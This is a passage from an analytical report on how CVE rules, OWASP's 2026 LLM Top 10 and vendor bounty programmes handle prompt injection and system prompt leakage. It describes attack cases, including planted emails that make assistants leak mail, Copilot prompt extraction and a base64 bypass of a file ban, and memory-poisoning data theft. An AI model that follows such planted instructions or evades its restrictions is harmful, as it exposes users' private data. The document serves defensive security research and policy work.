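| A rule about which requests to refuse | Hidden context exposure; serious only if the rule is the sole protection | Not for the text, but possibly for a missing permission check |
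| A list of tools and their parameters | Hidden context exposure, and perhaps excessive agency | Rarely for the list, but possibly for an unsafe tool |
| A working database password | Hidden context exposure and sensitive information disclosure | Yes, if the password belongs to the product |

The instruction on tone has no security impact, so under the CVE Program's rules the company should not treat its disclosure as a vulnerability. Some vendors publish such text themselves. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024, and xAI put the prompts for its chatbot Grok on GitHub in May 2025. Unplanned disclosure can still embarrass a company. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in 2023 outsiders extracted the prompts of Microsoft's Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI, revealing Bing Chat's internal codename, "Sydney",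 and My AI's content filters.

The risk from a leaked refusal rule depends on what the rule forbids. If it bans crude jokes, a user who reads it may find a way to get one, which is not much of a security problem. A leaked rule against searching other people's mailboxes is useless to an attacker if the harness also forbids the search. If the harness allows it, anyone who persuades the model to break the rule can read a colleague's mail, and a CNA should assign an identifier for the missing check. The record should describe unauthorised access to mail rather than the leak, because the company could rewrite or hide the rule without adding the check.

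The tool list is harder to grade. SecureFlag describes a case in which an attacker obtains the names and parameters of an application's tools, but no credential, and gains concrete targets for later injections. If the list reveals that the email assistant can send messages without the user's approval, an attacker can write a more precise instruction into the next malicious email. Still, the disclosure hasn't yet damaged anyone's data, and the same list may be in the product's public documentation. A CNA would have a better case for assigning the identifier to the assistant's ability to send messages without approval. Within OWASP's list, though, the exposure clearly belongs under LLM08, and SecureFlag recommends showing the model only the tools that each task requires.

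A working password in the prompt is the clearest case, but it still matters whose password it is. If every installed copy of the assistant contains the same password to the company's database, the flaw is in the product, customers may have to update, and the case for an identifier is very strong. If the assistant is a hosted service, the company can replace the password itself, and the case depends on what the database contained and whether anybody got in. If a customer put the password in their own prompt, the product may have no flaw. The customer then needs to revoke the password and move it, as one developer did with an exposed key after Yang and colleagues reported it, according to Promptfoo.

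After the company replaces the password and moves it to the harness, the same request will probably still make the model recite its prompt. A CVE record for the exposed password can list the version in which the company removed it from the prompt, but a record titled "system prompt leakage" would have no such version to list.

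## How does OWASP rank these risks, and what does a rank show?

A CNA considers flaws one at a time and can assign an identifier to each one it finds, but OWASP's volunteers have only ten places to fill, so they have to decide which risks matter most and in what order. The 2026 order is based mostly on a vote and, for the first time, partly on recorded incidents. Prompt injection ranked surprisingly low in the incident data.

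### Three editions and the current order

Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the list first appeared in 2023. Prompt injection then seemed like SQL injection, a problem that careful developers could largely avoid, but Wilson now considers prompt injection unavoidable.

The second edition is called the 2025 list, although its cover is dated 18 November 2024. The third came out in August 2026 and has 122 pages, up from 46, according to the security firm Citadelo. Prompt injection ranked first in all three. The 2026 order, which Invicti reproduces with OWASP's numbering, is as follows.

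| 2026 | Risk | What it covers | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of personal data, trade secrets or credentials | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or freedom than the task requires | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Unsafe models, datasets or software packages from outside | 3 |
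| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with the data that shapes a model or that it draws on | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs or disrupts the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong but credible output that people or software act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Disclosure of instructions and other context hidden from users | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search systems that find documents for a model | 8 |
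| 10 | Improper output handling | Passing a model's output to people or software without checking it | 5 |

Some reports number the list differently. ReversingLabs, for example, swaps the sixth and seventh places. OWASP's own website was also confusing at first. According to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a guide on a Taiwanese IT site, the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 5 August, while another page already offered the new one.

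OWASP's risk numbers need a year because LLM07 meant system prompt leakage in 2025 and means misinformation in 2026. The Open WebUI advisories cite "LLM07:2025", which includes the year.

### How votes and incidents produce an order

For the earlier editions, OWASP relied on the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. The 2026 method has four steps:

1. Practitioners vote on which risks matter most.
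2. The project collects records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. This produced 7,714 records.
3. Automatic classifiers read the records and sort those with enough detail. They could sort 6,639, or 86%.
4. The project combines the two results, with three-quarters of the weight on the vote and one quarter on the incident data.

The project leads deliberately gave the data only a quarter of the weight in the ranking. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), they call the list "a consensus product" that one noisy year of data should not overturn. They also say the data can still move a risk by a tier when it disagrees sharply with the vote.

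This happened with misinformation. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data, and it rose two places. Both the vote and the data supported a higher rank for excessive agency. Unbounded consumption rose mainly because voters had become more concerned about costs.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how a risk can stay first overall despite a low incident rank. Each risk has a vote score and an incident score from 0 to 100, and the combined score is 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

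| Risk (all scores invented) | Vote | Incidents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 96 | 10 | 72 + 2.5 = 74.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 80 | 52.5 + 20 = 72.5 |
| Excessive agency | 64 | 76 | 48 + 19 = 67 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 88 | 22.5 + 22 = 44.5 |
| Hidden context exposure | 40 | 20 | 30 + 5 = 35 |

In this example, prompt injection has the lowest incident score but still ranks first because its lead in the vote is so large. Misinformation ranks above hidden context exposure despite a lower vote score. Reducing the vote's weight just from 75% to 70% would put sensitive information disclosure first, with 73 points to prompt injection's 70.2.

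OWASP probably combines scores rather than positions, because averaging the positions would give a different winner. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If it was second in both, its average position is 2. Prompt injection was first in the vote but eleventh at best in the data, so its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, which would put it behind sensitive information disclosure. Either the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote counted, or the project leads applied further judgment.

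### What OWASP counts as an incident

Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them, whereas the word "incident" suggests that an attacker or a malfunction harmed someone.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), a public dataset of nearly the same size, shows how broadly "incident" can be defined. Its 7,725 entries in June included real attacks, but also published vulnerabilities, research attacks with a credible demonstration, and reproducible findings by testers. According to its documentation, it even includes one entry for each type of test in an NVIDIA scanner. The similar size doesn't show that OWASP used this dataset, and OWASP may have applied a stricter definition.

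The ranking also depends on the mix of sources. A database of AI harm will contain many cases in which a model was wrong and somebody believed it. A vulnerability database would rarely record such cases. If OWASP had taken more records from the first kind of database and fewer from the second, misinformation would probably have ranked even higher, though the risk itself would have been the same.

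### Why did prompt injection rank so low in the incident data?

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident data alone, so ten other categories must each have had at least as many records. If the classifiers assigned each record to only one category, prompt injection can have accounted for at most one eleventh of the 6,639 records, or about 600.

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. On this view, the count reflects mature security teams' spending on defence and understates the risk they face. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs much the same.

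This explanation has some merit. Developers have known about prompt injection for longer than about most other risks specific to language models, and a blocked attack rarely produces a public record. But it also has two weaknesses.

Many products in vulnerability databases don't come from mature security teams. One example is the film manager MoviePilot, whose CVE record gives no fixed version. Strong defences at large companies wouldn't reduce the number of flaws researchers find in such products.

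It is also unclear which defences could have had such a large effect. Wilson says attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, the successful defence would have to be containment, which limits what a model can do after it follows a planted instruction. But containment is also the main remedy for excessive agency, which ranks high in the incident data. This objection isn't conclusive, because an agent with too many permissions can delete files by mistake without any attacker. Still, if teams were containing their models well enough to keep prompt injection out of the top ten, excessive agency should probably cause fewer incidents too.

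Another explanation, inferred from how the databases work, is that prompt injections happen but aren't recorded there, or are recorded under another description. A flaw without an identifier may never enter a vulnerability database, and the Gemini calendar flaw appears to have none. Flaws in hosted services are especially likely to be missing.

Missing records lower a category's rank only if they affect that category more than others. Prompt injection records are plausibly missing more often, because vendors disagree about whether it is a vulnerability, whereas few would dispute a flaw that lets a stranger run code without involving the model. But nobody has measured the difference, and records of poisoned models may be missing just as often.

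How people describe the recorded flaws may matter more. Ma and colleagues found that flaws that depend on a language model often have older CWE numbers. OWASP's classifiers process the records themselves, so they could in principle identify a prompt injection with the wrong CWE number. But if the only detail in a record is that an attacker can run commands through a chat assistant, a classifier may label the flaw improper output handling or excessive agency instead. The 1,075 records that the classifiers couldn't sort may also include prompt injections with very short descriptions.

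OWASP's own diagram of the ten risks shows why one label is often not enough. Eric describes it as three rings, with ways into a system on the outside, risks that amplify an attack in the middle, and final effects at the centre. In the email assistant's image trick, the way in is prompt injection, the amplifier is improper output handling (which in the 2026 edition covers windows that load images automatically), and the effect is sensitive information disclosure. A classifier that had to choose one category could reasonably choose any of these three.

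The false summary is just as ambiguous, because OWASP defines misinformation broadly enough to include a misleading answer that an attacker planted. If the record includes only the assistant's false answer about a payment, the case would count towards misinformation.

The sample of advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled by hand gives some support to this explanation. They could apply several OWASP categories to one advisory, and the 18% share they found for prompt injection is about twice the maximum possible in OWASP's data if each record had only one label. More than half of the prompt injection advisories also had another label, so a one-label rule could have hidden many of them. But their sample covered only open-source packages, while OWASP also included an AI-harm database, so the two shares aren't directly comparable.

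Practitioners may also overrate prompt injection, because it makes for memorable demonstrations and security staff spend their days thinking about attackers. The incident data count cases without measuring their cost, so they don't support the conclusion drawn by Mend.io, which sells security software for developers, that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. But practitioners may well think too much about attackers and too little about ordinary errors.

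Incomplete and ambiguous records seem to explain the low count better than strong defences do, though both probably contribute. The count would also be low if the databases were missing most of the attacks, so it can't confirm Invicti's interpretation that the defences are working.

### What data would settle it

Relabelling a sample of the records would be the easiest way to test whether the original labels explain prompt injection's low rank. Several people could read, say, 500 of the 6,639 records, chosen at random, and mark every category that applies, including how the attacker got in. If prompt injection's share rose from perhaps 5% to 20%, the labels would explain much of its low rank, but not if it stayed near 5%. Including some of the 1,075 unsorted records would show whether many injections were missed because their descriptions were too short.

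Another possible test comes from OWASP's older list for web applications. According to *Top 10 2017 Methodology and Data*, OWASP measured how many of the tested applications had at least one flaw of a given type for the 2017 edition. This avoided a problem with counting individual findings: an automated tool reports every instance of a flaw, while a human tester usually reports it once with a few examples. It also provided a denominator, the number of applications tested, which a count of incidents lacks.

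Testers could do the same for applications built on language models by trying one set of indirect injections on 300 products and recording whether the model followed the planted text and whether harm resulted. If OWASP is right, products from companies with well-funded security teams should do much better than the rest. If most products failed regardless of who made them, and the public databases listed few of the flaws, the problem would be the databases' incomplete coverage.

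Vendors hold the third kind of data, which is how many prompt injection reports they accepted as valid and how many of those received an identifier or a public advisory. If they published both figures for prompt injection and for other types of flaw, readers could tell whether prompt injections are left out of the public record unusually often.

### Vendors, voters and sponsors

Many of the people who make and fund the list work for companies that sell security products. Wilson, who led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros, is also chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, Constantin (2026) discusses a column by Wilson about the list and advises readers to keep both roles in mind.

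In September, OWASP (2026) announced that F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo had become sponsors of the project that publishes the list. The same announcement promoted a directory of AI security products and quoted several AI security companies, including Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury said that excessive agency's third place shows companies where to start. Trend Micro describes itself as a Gold Sponsor in *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*.

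None of this shows that a sponsor influenced the order. People who sell defences also see many attacks, and the list would lose much of its expertise without them. A more likely problem is that voters who spend all day blocking injections will tend to see injection as the main risk, and a vote by hundreds of people in similar jobs may reinforce that tendency. OWASP could check for this by publishing separate results for voters who work for security vendors and voters who build or run applications.

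After a session on data collection at an OWASP summit in London, Miessler, who later wrote about prompt injection, argued that vendors' data were heavily skewed by what they sold and what their testers knew how to find (*OWASP Top 10 lists are art not science*, 2017). He described the lists as the work of a few experts doing their best with limited data and a spreadsheet. He thought the results were usually good but objected to presenting them as science.

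Miessler also supported adding data on breaches, because breaches show what works for attackers. The 2026 edition moves toward this by including incident data, and the project leads are fairly open about how much weight they gave it. But a vulnerability database records possible failures more often than actual ones, so it can only partly replace breach data.

### What a rank is useful for

The list works well as a syllabus. A developer who has never heard of indirect prompt injection will find it in the first entry, along with attack scenarios and precautions. The order hardly matters for teaching, because a course would cover all ten risks anyway.

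The list is also a reasonable starting point for a design review. The project leads mainly advise teams to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. A team designing the email assistant could ask how each of the ten entries applies to a message from a stranger. Eric read the precautions in all ten and found that six depend mainly on limiting privileges, checking permissions outside the model, and validating data before other software uses it. The supply chain and poisoning entries require checks on where models and data came from. Unbounded consumption requires spending limits, and misinformation requires verifying answers. A team could plan its work more easily around these groups than around the ranks.

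Testers can turn the entries into test cases. For prompt injection, they might hide instructions in an email, an attachment and an image, since the 2026 edition also covers attacks through images and audio. Buyers can use the list to write questions for vendors. A vendor is likely to say yes if asked whether it protects against prompt injection, so it is more useful to ask what the assistant can send, delete or load without the user's approval after it has followed a planted instruction.

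Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with part of this advice. He told ReversingLabs that restricting agents also limits their ability to find and repair their own security gaps, and that he would put more effort into detecting failures quickly. That may make sense for an agent that maintains software under close observation. It is less convincing for the email assistant, because the stranger would already have the mail by the time anyone detected the leak.

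The list also helps people who have to work with several standards. An appendix in the 2026 edition maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, replacing the links that used to follow each entry:

- **From MITRE:** ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI systems; ATT&CK, which does the same for attacks on computer systems generally; and CWE.
- **From NIST:** the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to managing AI risks in an organisation, and AI 600-1, its supplement on generative AI.
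- **From OWASP itself:** the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, guidance on data security for generative AI, and a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.
- **From the Cloud Security Alliance:** the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security measures.

A company that already reports on its risks under NIST's framework can use the appendix to see where prompt injection belongs in those reports. A tester can start from the same OWASP entry and look up known attack techniques in ATLAS. The mappings refer to fixed versions of each framework, so they stay the same when a framework changes and become outdated over time. MITRE released CWE 5.0 in October 2026, after OWASP had published its appendix. A mapping shows only that two documents cover related subjects, not that a company has taken any of the precautions.

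### What a rank cannot show about a product

The image trick shows the danger of addressing risks in rank order. The most direct remedy is to block the images, which belongs under improper output handling, the last entry on the list. A company that worked through the first five entries and then ran out of money might leave the leak open. Patel warns that improper output handling fell in the ranking because the risks above it became more urgent, and that it is no safer than before. OWASP widened the entry in 2026.

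First place also doesn't show that prompt injection is common or severe in a particular product. The newsletter and mailbox versions of the email assistant are both exposed to it, but the possible damage differs greatly. To compare such products, a buyer would need to know what each can access and which actions require approval. Eric similarly concludes from OWASP's diagram that a team should first decide which effects its system can't tolerate, since no order of repairs suits every system.

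Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third while companies were deploying more agents, but OWASP changed its method in the same edition, and several entries now have a different scope. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition, but this is a poor measure of progress because the danger could fall by half and it would still rank first if voters considered the other nine risks less important.

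Many products also fall partly outside the list, which OWASP intends for models used as components of an application. In December 2025 it published a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for models that call tools, keep memory between sessions and trigger further actions. An email assistant that only writes summaries fits the first list. If it can also send invitations or keep a stranger's instruction in memory between sessions, its developers need both. A vendor that says it has "covered the OWASP Top 10" should therefore be able to say which list and edition it means, and how its assistant handled a malicious email in testing.

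## Which reports of prompt-level flaws do AI vendors accept?

Someone who finds a prompt injection in a hosted assistant normally reports it to the company that runs the assistant. That company is often the CNA for its own products, and the CVE rules give it wide discretion. It may therefore decide whether the report describes a vulnerability and whether to pay for it, fix anything or assign an identifier.

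CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* describes a report that Microsoft accepted from the security firm Varonis, which had found a way to steal data by combining three modest flaws in Copilot, including a form of prompt injection. Microsoft rated the combination critical, assigned it CVE-2026-42824 and issued a patch. If Microsoft had rejected the report, the flaw might have received neither a patch nor a CVE identifier unless someone outside the company pushed for them.

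Many vendors state in advance which reports they want. Some publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells researchers how to report a flaw and what the vendor will do in return. Others run a bug bounty programme, which also pays for valid reports.

### What 264 vendors' policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle such reports. They took the vendors from lists of AI products kept by the market research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, search engines and the vendors' own websites for each company's policy. They found a way to report flaws at 168 vendors (64%), though 21 of those offered only a contact address or a similar channel. They found none at the other 96, and point out that someone with a flaw to report would probably have the same trouble.

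Of the 264 vendors, 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that make models, about half did. Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles.

| Profile | Vendors (share of 264) | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | The vendor explains how it handles AI reports, or offers a separate channel for them | Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI |
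| Silent | 115 (44%) | The vendor takes security reports but has written nothing about AI | Cursor, Zoom, Samsung |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | The vendor has no reporting channel (96) or refuses AI reports (7) | Tripadvisor, Nubank |

"Restrictive" is a slightly misleading name, since nearly all the vendors in that group have no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may also still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor has such a policy, but has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, and published an advisory about it.

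OWASP's list has changed how researchers can report flaws to the silent group. Forty-nine of those vendors take reports through a bounty platform, and two of the largest platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, have added the OWASP categories to their own classifications. A researcher can therefore label a report as prompt injection even when the vendor has never written about the subject, though the vendor can still reject the report.

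The study's figures on particular types of flaw have a much smaller base, because they count only the policies that name each type.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Extracting the model itself | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
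| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its maker has forbidden, such as instructions for a crime. The person who types it usually wants the answer, whereas an indirect prompt injection works against someone other than the person who wrote it.

The 71% for prompt injection represents ten of 14 policies, and those ten vendors make up about 4% of the full sample. The real acceptance rate is probably higher, because a vendor whose policy doesn't mention prompt injection may still accept a report of it under its general rules, as Cursor did.

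Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that they defined by the result. Their policies contained 32 mentions of violations of a security goal, such as data access or system integrity, and 29 (91%) put the flaw in scope. This fits Thacker's advice to name a report after what the attacker achieved. A vendor has less to dispute in a report with "another customer's files" in the title than in one titled "prompt injection".

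Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for exclusion, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited results that nobody could reproduce, and four considered the risk low. Only two said they couldn't patch the problem, although the lack of a general fix is prominent in the debate over whether prompt injection is a vulnerability.

### The conditions the largest companies set

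Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all accept some reports of prompt injection, and each considers how the attack affects people other than the attacker. Microsoft's severity rules for AI systems rate an injection as critical if, without any action by the victim, it lets the attacker take the victim's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf. If the victim has to click something, the rating is important. The rules for Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, exclude injections that affect only the attacker.

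Google (2023) considered an injection in scope if the victim couldn't see it and it changed the victim's account or assets, or if it reached a tool whose answers were used to make decisions directly affecting users. The Gemini calendar flaw seems to meet the first condition. Google fixed it but apparently didn't assign it a CVE identifier.

OpenAI's security bounty rules, as posted on Bugcrowd by November 2025, exclude reports about the content of prompts and responses unless there is also a directly verifiable security impact. In March 2026, OpenAI added a safety bounty that explicitly covers third-party prompt injection (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, an attacker's text must hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and the attack must work at least 50% of the time.

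That threshold makes reports easier to check, because a model may respond differently each time, but it measures danger poorly. Suppose a planted email gets the assistant to leak mail in one attempt out of five. An attacker who sends it to 1,000 users could steal mail from about 200 of them, yet the attack would fall below OpenAI's threshold. A researcher may be able to reword the email until it works more often, but that takes time the attacker doesn't need to spend.

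OpenAI says its safety bounty covers risks that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It can therefore pay for a successful prompt injection without conceding that the product has a vulnerability, and only vulnerabilities can receive CVE identifiers. Staff may move a report between the safety and security bounty programmes, so a researcher who wants a CVE record as well as a reward has reason to ask which programme accepted it.

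Microsoft also pays more for reports that describe the damage. For a complete report of a critical flaw in Copilot, it offers $8,000 for "inference manipulation" (the category that includes prompt injection), $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection. A report that fits several categories earns the highest applicable amount. Piao and colleagues found no general pattern of lower pay for AI flaws. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

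The companies are less receptive to reports of jailbreaks. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm to users hard to assess. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from both public programmes but sometimes invites researchers to private ones on specific dangers, such as biological weapons. Microsoft reviews reports of harmful content separately from security flaws and doesn't normally pay for them under the Copilot programme.

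Anthropic is more welcoming. Piao and colleagues quote its invitation to report any safety concerns about Claude, and they say it expanded its bounty programme because it believes safeguards will improve with time and attention. They mention no specific condition that Anthropic sets for prompt injection.

The companies differ most on leaked system prompts. Microsoft's severity rules state that extracting a system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability", and they make no exception based on the prompt's contents. In 2023, Google accepted such reports only if the prompt held sensitive information. OpenAI's safety bounty covers flaws that expose its proprietary information, which might include a system prompt, but its only specific example is information about how its models reason. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI models, lists prompt extraction as a low-severity flaw. The question hardly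 applies to Anthropic's Claude apps, because their prompts are public.

Google's condition is the most sensible of these because it depends on what the prompt contains. Microsoft's blanket rule is simpler to apply and would stop many harmless reports, but it could lead staff sorting reports to dismiss a leaked credential because of how the researcher found it. Microsoft does protect some other hidden context. It rates a flaw "important" if an attacker can use it to extract another user's confidential input to the model.

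The table applies these rules to reports about the email assistant, as if each company had sold it.

| What the researcher demonstrates | Microsoft | Google (2023 rules) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's message makes the assistant leak private mail | Accepts it | Probably accepts it, most clearly if the attack also changes the account | Accepts it if it works at least half the time |
| A stranger's message causes a false summary | Doubtful | Might accept it if somebody uses the summary for decisions that affect users | Doubtful without plausible, material harm |
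| A user extracts rules about tone | Rejects it | Rejects it | Probably rejects it |
| A user extracts a working database password | Rejects it as a prompt leak but might accept it as an exposed credential | Accepts it | Probably accepts it as a security flaw |

The false summary again fits the vendors' criteria poorly. Microsoft lists manipulation of a model's output as a possible impact of prompt injection, but it assesses content separately, and its category for false information concerns attempts to mislead the public. Google's clause on decisions fits best. It would cover a case where an accounts department paid invoices based on the summary, though perhaps not one where a reader was only misinformed.

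### The dispute over Microsoft Copilot

Early in January 2026, the news site BleepingComputer reported a disagreement between Microsoft and John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer who had reported four problems in Copilot. TecnetOne, a technology company that summarised the case on its blog, describes them as follows:

- Prompt injection, whether direct or indirect, could make Copilot reveal its system prompt.
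- A user could get around Copilot's ban on certain types of file by encoding the file as base64, which represents any file as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. Copilot accepted the result as text, and could then rebuild the file and analyse it.
- A user could run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

Microsoft closed the cases without accepting any of them as a vulnerability. Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) quotes Microsoft, in Japanese translation, as saying that it judged the reports against its published criteria. It said a case can fall out of scope if nobody has crossed a security boundary, if the effect is limited to the reporter's own environment, or if the exposed information is not very sensitive.

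Russell tried the same inputs on Anthropic's Claude, which refused them. He concluded that Microsoft had failed to validate input properly. This was a good reply to others in the discussion, who blamed a general limitation of language models.

The comparison with Claude suggests that Microsoft could have prevented the behaviour, at least for those inputs, but it doesn't establish that the behaviour harmed anyone, since companies can prevent harmless behaviour too. Claude's refusal of a handful of prompts also doesn't show that it enforces a boundary, because a reworded request might have succeeded.

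Russell and Microsoft disagree about when evading a restriction is a security problem. Russell thinks an attacker shouldn't be able to evade any control that the product tries to enforce. Microsoft asks whether the evasion gave someone access to data or powers that belong to another person or to Microsoft. A user who gets around a rule in their own session without gaining such access has therefore exposed a security problem by Russell's test but not by Microsoft's. The CVE Program's definition allows both readings because a vulnerability can violate an implicit security policy, and the two sides disagree about which of Copilot's restrictions express such a policy.

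Microsoft has the better case on the system prompt. Its decision followed a published rule, and neither TecnetOne nor Mynavi News mentions a password or private data in the prompt. Even in the indirect version, Copilot would show its prompt to the user, and the stranger who planted the instruction would need another method to see it.

The commands also seem a weak basis for a vulnerability, as long as they stayed inside the isolated environment. OpenAI tells researchers that running Python code in its own sandbox is an intended feature. It also explains how to check whether they have escaped the sandbox, since an escape would be a serious flaw. By that standard, Russell had reached Copilot's sandbox but had not escaped it.

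Russell's case is stronger on the file ban, because base64, a very common encoding, defeated a restriction that Copilot had. The bypass could help an attacker if Microsoft blocks those files because the software that opens them is easy to attack, but it is harmless if the ban only spares users from uploading files that Copilot handles badly. The CVE rules exclude imperfect defences, but a file check that ignores base64 might be ineffective enough that the exclusion doesn't apply. Microsoft's published explanation lists general reasons for exclusion without matching them to individual reports, so an outsider can't tell which reason applied to the files.

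Microsoft patched a different Copilot flaw reported the same month, which had the kind of impact the company recognises. In TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Varonis researchers describe how one malicious link could hijack a victim's Copilot session and keep extracting information. According to HackingPassion, a personal security blog, the data at risk included the victim's recent files and conversation history. Reprompt and Russell's system prompt leak both relied on Copilot following instructions it should have ignored, but only Reprompt put another user's data at risk.

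A later case complicates Microsoft's position on disclosure. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Varonis researchers asked Copilot about its own workings until the answers helped them find a way to steal data. Their attack used malicious web addresses and false entries in Copilot's memory. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, on its own servers. The fix addressed the theft, which was the right priority, but the case suggests that an assistant's answers about itself can save an attacker a good deal of work even when no single answer contains a secret.

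### Judging one's own product

A vendor that rejects a report avoids paying for a reward and a repair, and may also avoid bad publicity. Microsoft's bounty rules let it reject submissions at its "sole discretion", and it normally doesn't pay for types of flaw for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. Almost any prompt injection could fit that exclusion, since every large vendor is working on defences against it. These clauses govern payment, though, and Microsoft says a report that earns no money may still lead to a fix and a public acknowledgement.

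A 2024 example shows how the demand for impact works. A researcher told Microsoft that Copilot was vulnerable to ASCII smuggling, which hides data in characters that don't appear on screen. According to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. The researcher replied that the flaw would be worse as part of a longer attack, but got no response. In February the researcher submitted a complete attack that extracted sales data, and Microsoft opened a case three days later.

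Microsoft applied its criterion consistently, because the first report had shown a technique and the second showed stolen data. But the researcher worked, or at least waited, another three weeks before the company investigated a problem it already knew about. Many people would have given up after the first rejection. An attacker would have built the complete attack anyway, without reporting it.

The conflict of interest can persist after a vendor accepts a flaw. In July 2025 a researcher found that Copilot could summarise company files without leaving the usual entry in the customer's audit log. Briefly's *Microsoft mum about M365 Copilot on-demand security bypass* quotes the researcher's complaint that Microsoft rated the flaw important and fixed it but decided not to tell customers. The flaw was in the same product and the same people were judging it, though it wasn't a prompt injection.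 Customers who rely on those logs to investigate a leak or satisfy a regulator would have wanted to know that some entries were missing.

Vendors can fairly answer that only they know how they intended the product to work. An outsider can't tell whether running commands in Copilot's Linux environment is a mistake or a feature. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* note that the risks of misuse are often part of a useful feature, so the vendor may need to limit abuse without removing the feature. Companies also have limited staff, and Mynavi News finds it understandable that even Microsoft can't respond quickly to every report in which no user came to harm.

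Knowledge of the design matters in fewer cases than this answer implies. It is needed to judge the file ban, which depends on the purpose of the restriction, but not to judge the email assistant that sent a lawyer's correspondence to a stranger, because no vendor would say it had intended that. The argument is also more credible when the vendor wrote the design down beforehand. Researchers can learn from OpenAI's warning about its sandbox what is intended before they start work, whereas they have to take a vendor's word for it if the vendor calls something intended only after receiving a report.

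Researchers aren't neutral either. Bounty hunters earn money only when a vendor accepts their reports, and a security company gets publicity from an attack with a memorable name. Varonis, which found SearchLeak, Reprompt and the memory attack it called CoSnitch, sells data-protection products. This is a reason not to let reporters alone decide what counts as a vulnerability, though it doesn't make Varonis's findings wrong. The CVE Program partly addresses the problem because it can overrule a vendor on a public flaw, but its decision affects only the identifier and can't force anyone to repair a product.

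A rejected type of report can still influence what a vendor does. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* recounts how Microsoft tried increasingly hard to stop people from extracting Copilot's system prompt, although its rules don't treat such extraction as a vulnerability. The researcher once got the prompt by asking for it in German. By 2026 that no longer worked, and Copilot also refused to list its tools when asked directly.

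## Do listings change how vendors fix flaws?

Microsoft made Copilot's system prompt harder to extract while maintaining that extraction isn't a vulnerability, so a vendor may change a product without a listing. A listing could still speed up a fix, or prompt one the vendor wouldn't otherwise have made. The effect is hard to measure because a CVE record usually appears alongside other pressure on the vendor, such as a researcher's report, a conference talk or a news story.

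### How a listing could reach a vendor

| Route | What has to happen | CVE record or OWASP entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Customers or journalists notice the flaw and ask when the vendor will fix it | Mostly CVE |
| Scanners | A scanner matches the record to an installed version, and the customer updates | CVE only |
| Contracts | A buyer makes the vendor promise to fix or test for certain flaws | Both |
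| Legal duties | An authority sets a deadline for a flaw that attackers are exploiting | CVE in the US, neither in the EU |
| Shared vocabulary | The reporter, the vendor and the customer use the same name for the problem | Both |
| Training | Developers learn to avoid the flaw before release | Mostly OWASP |

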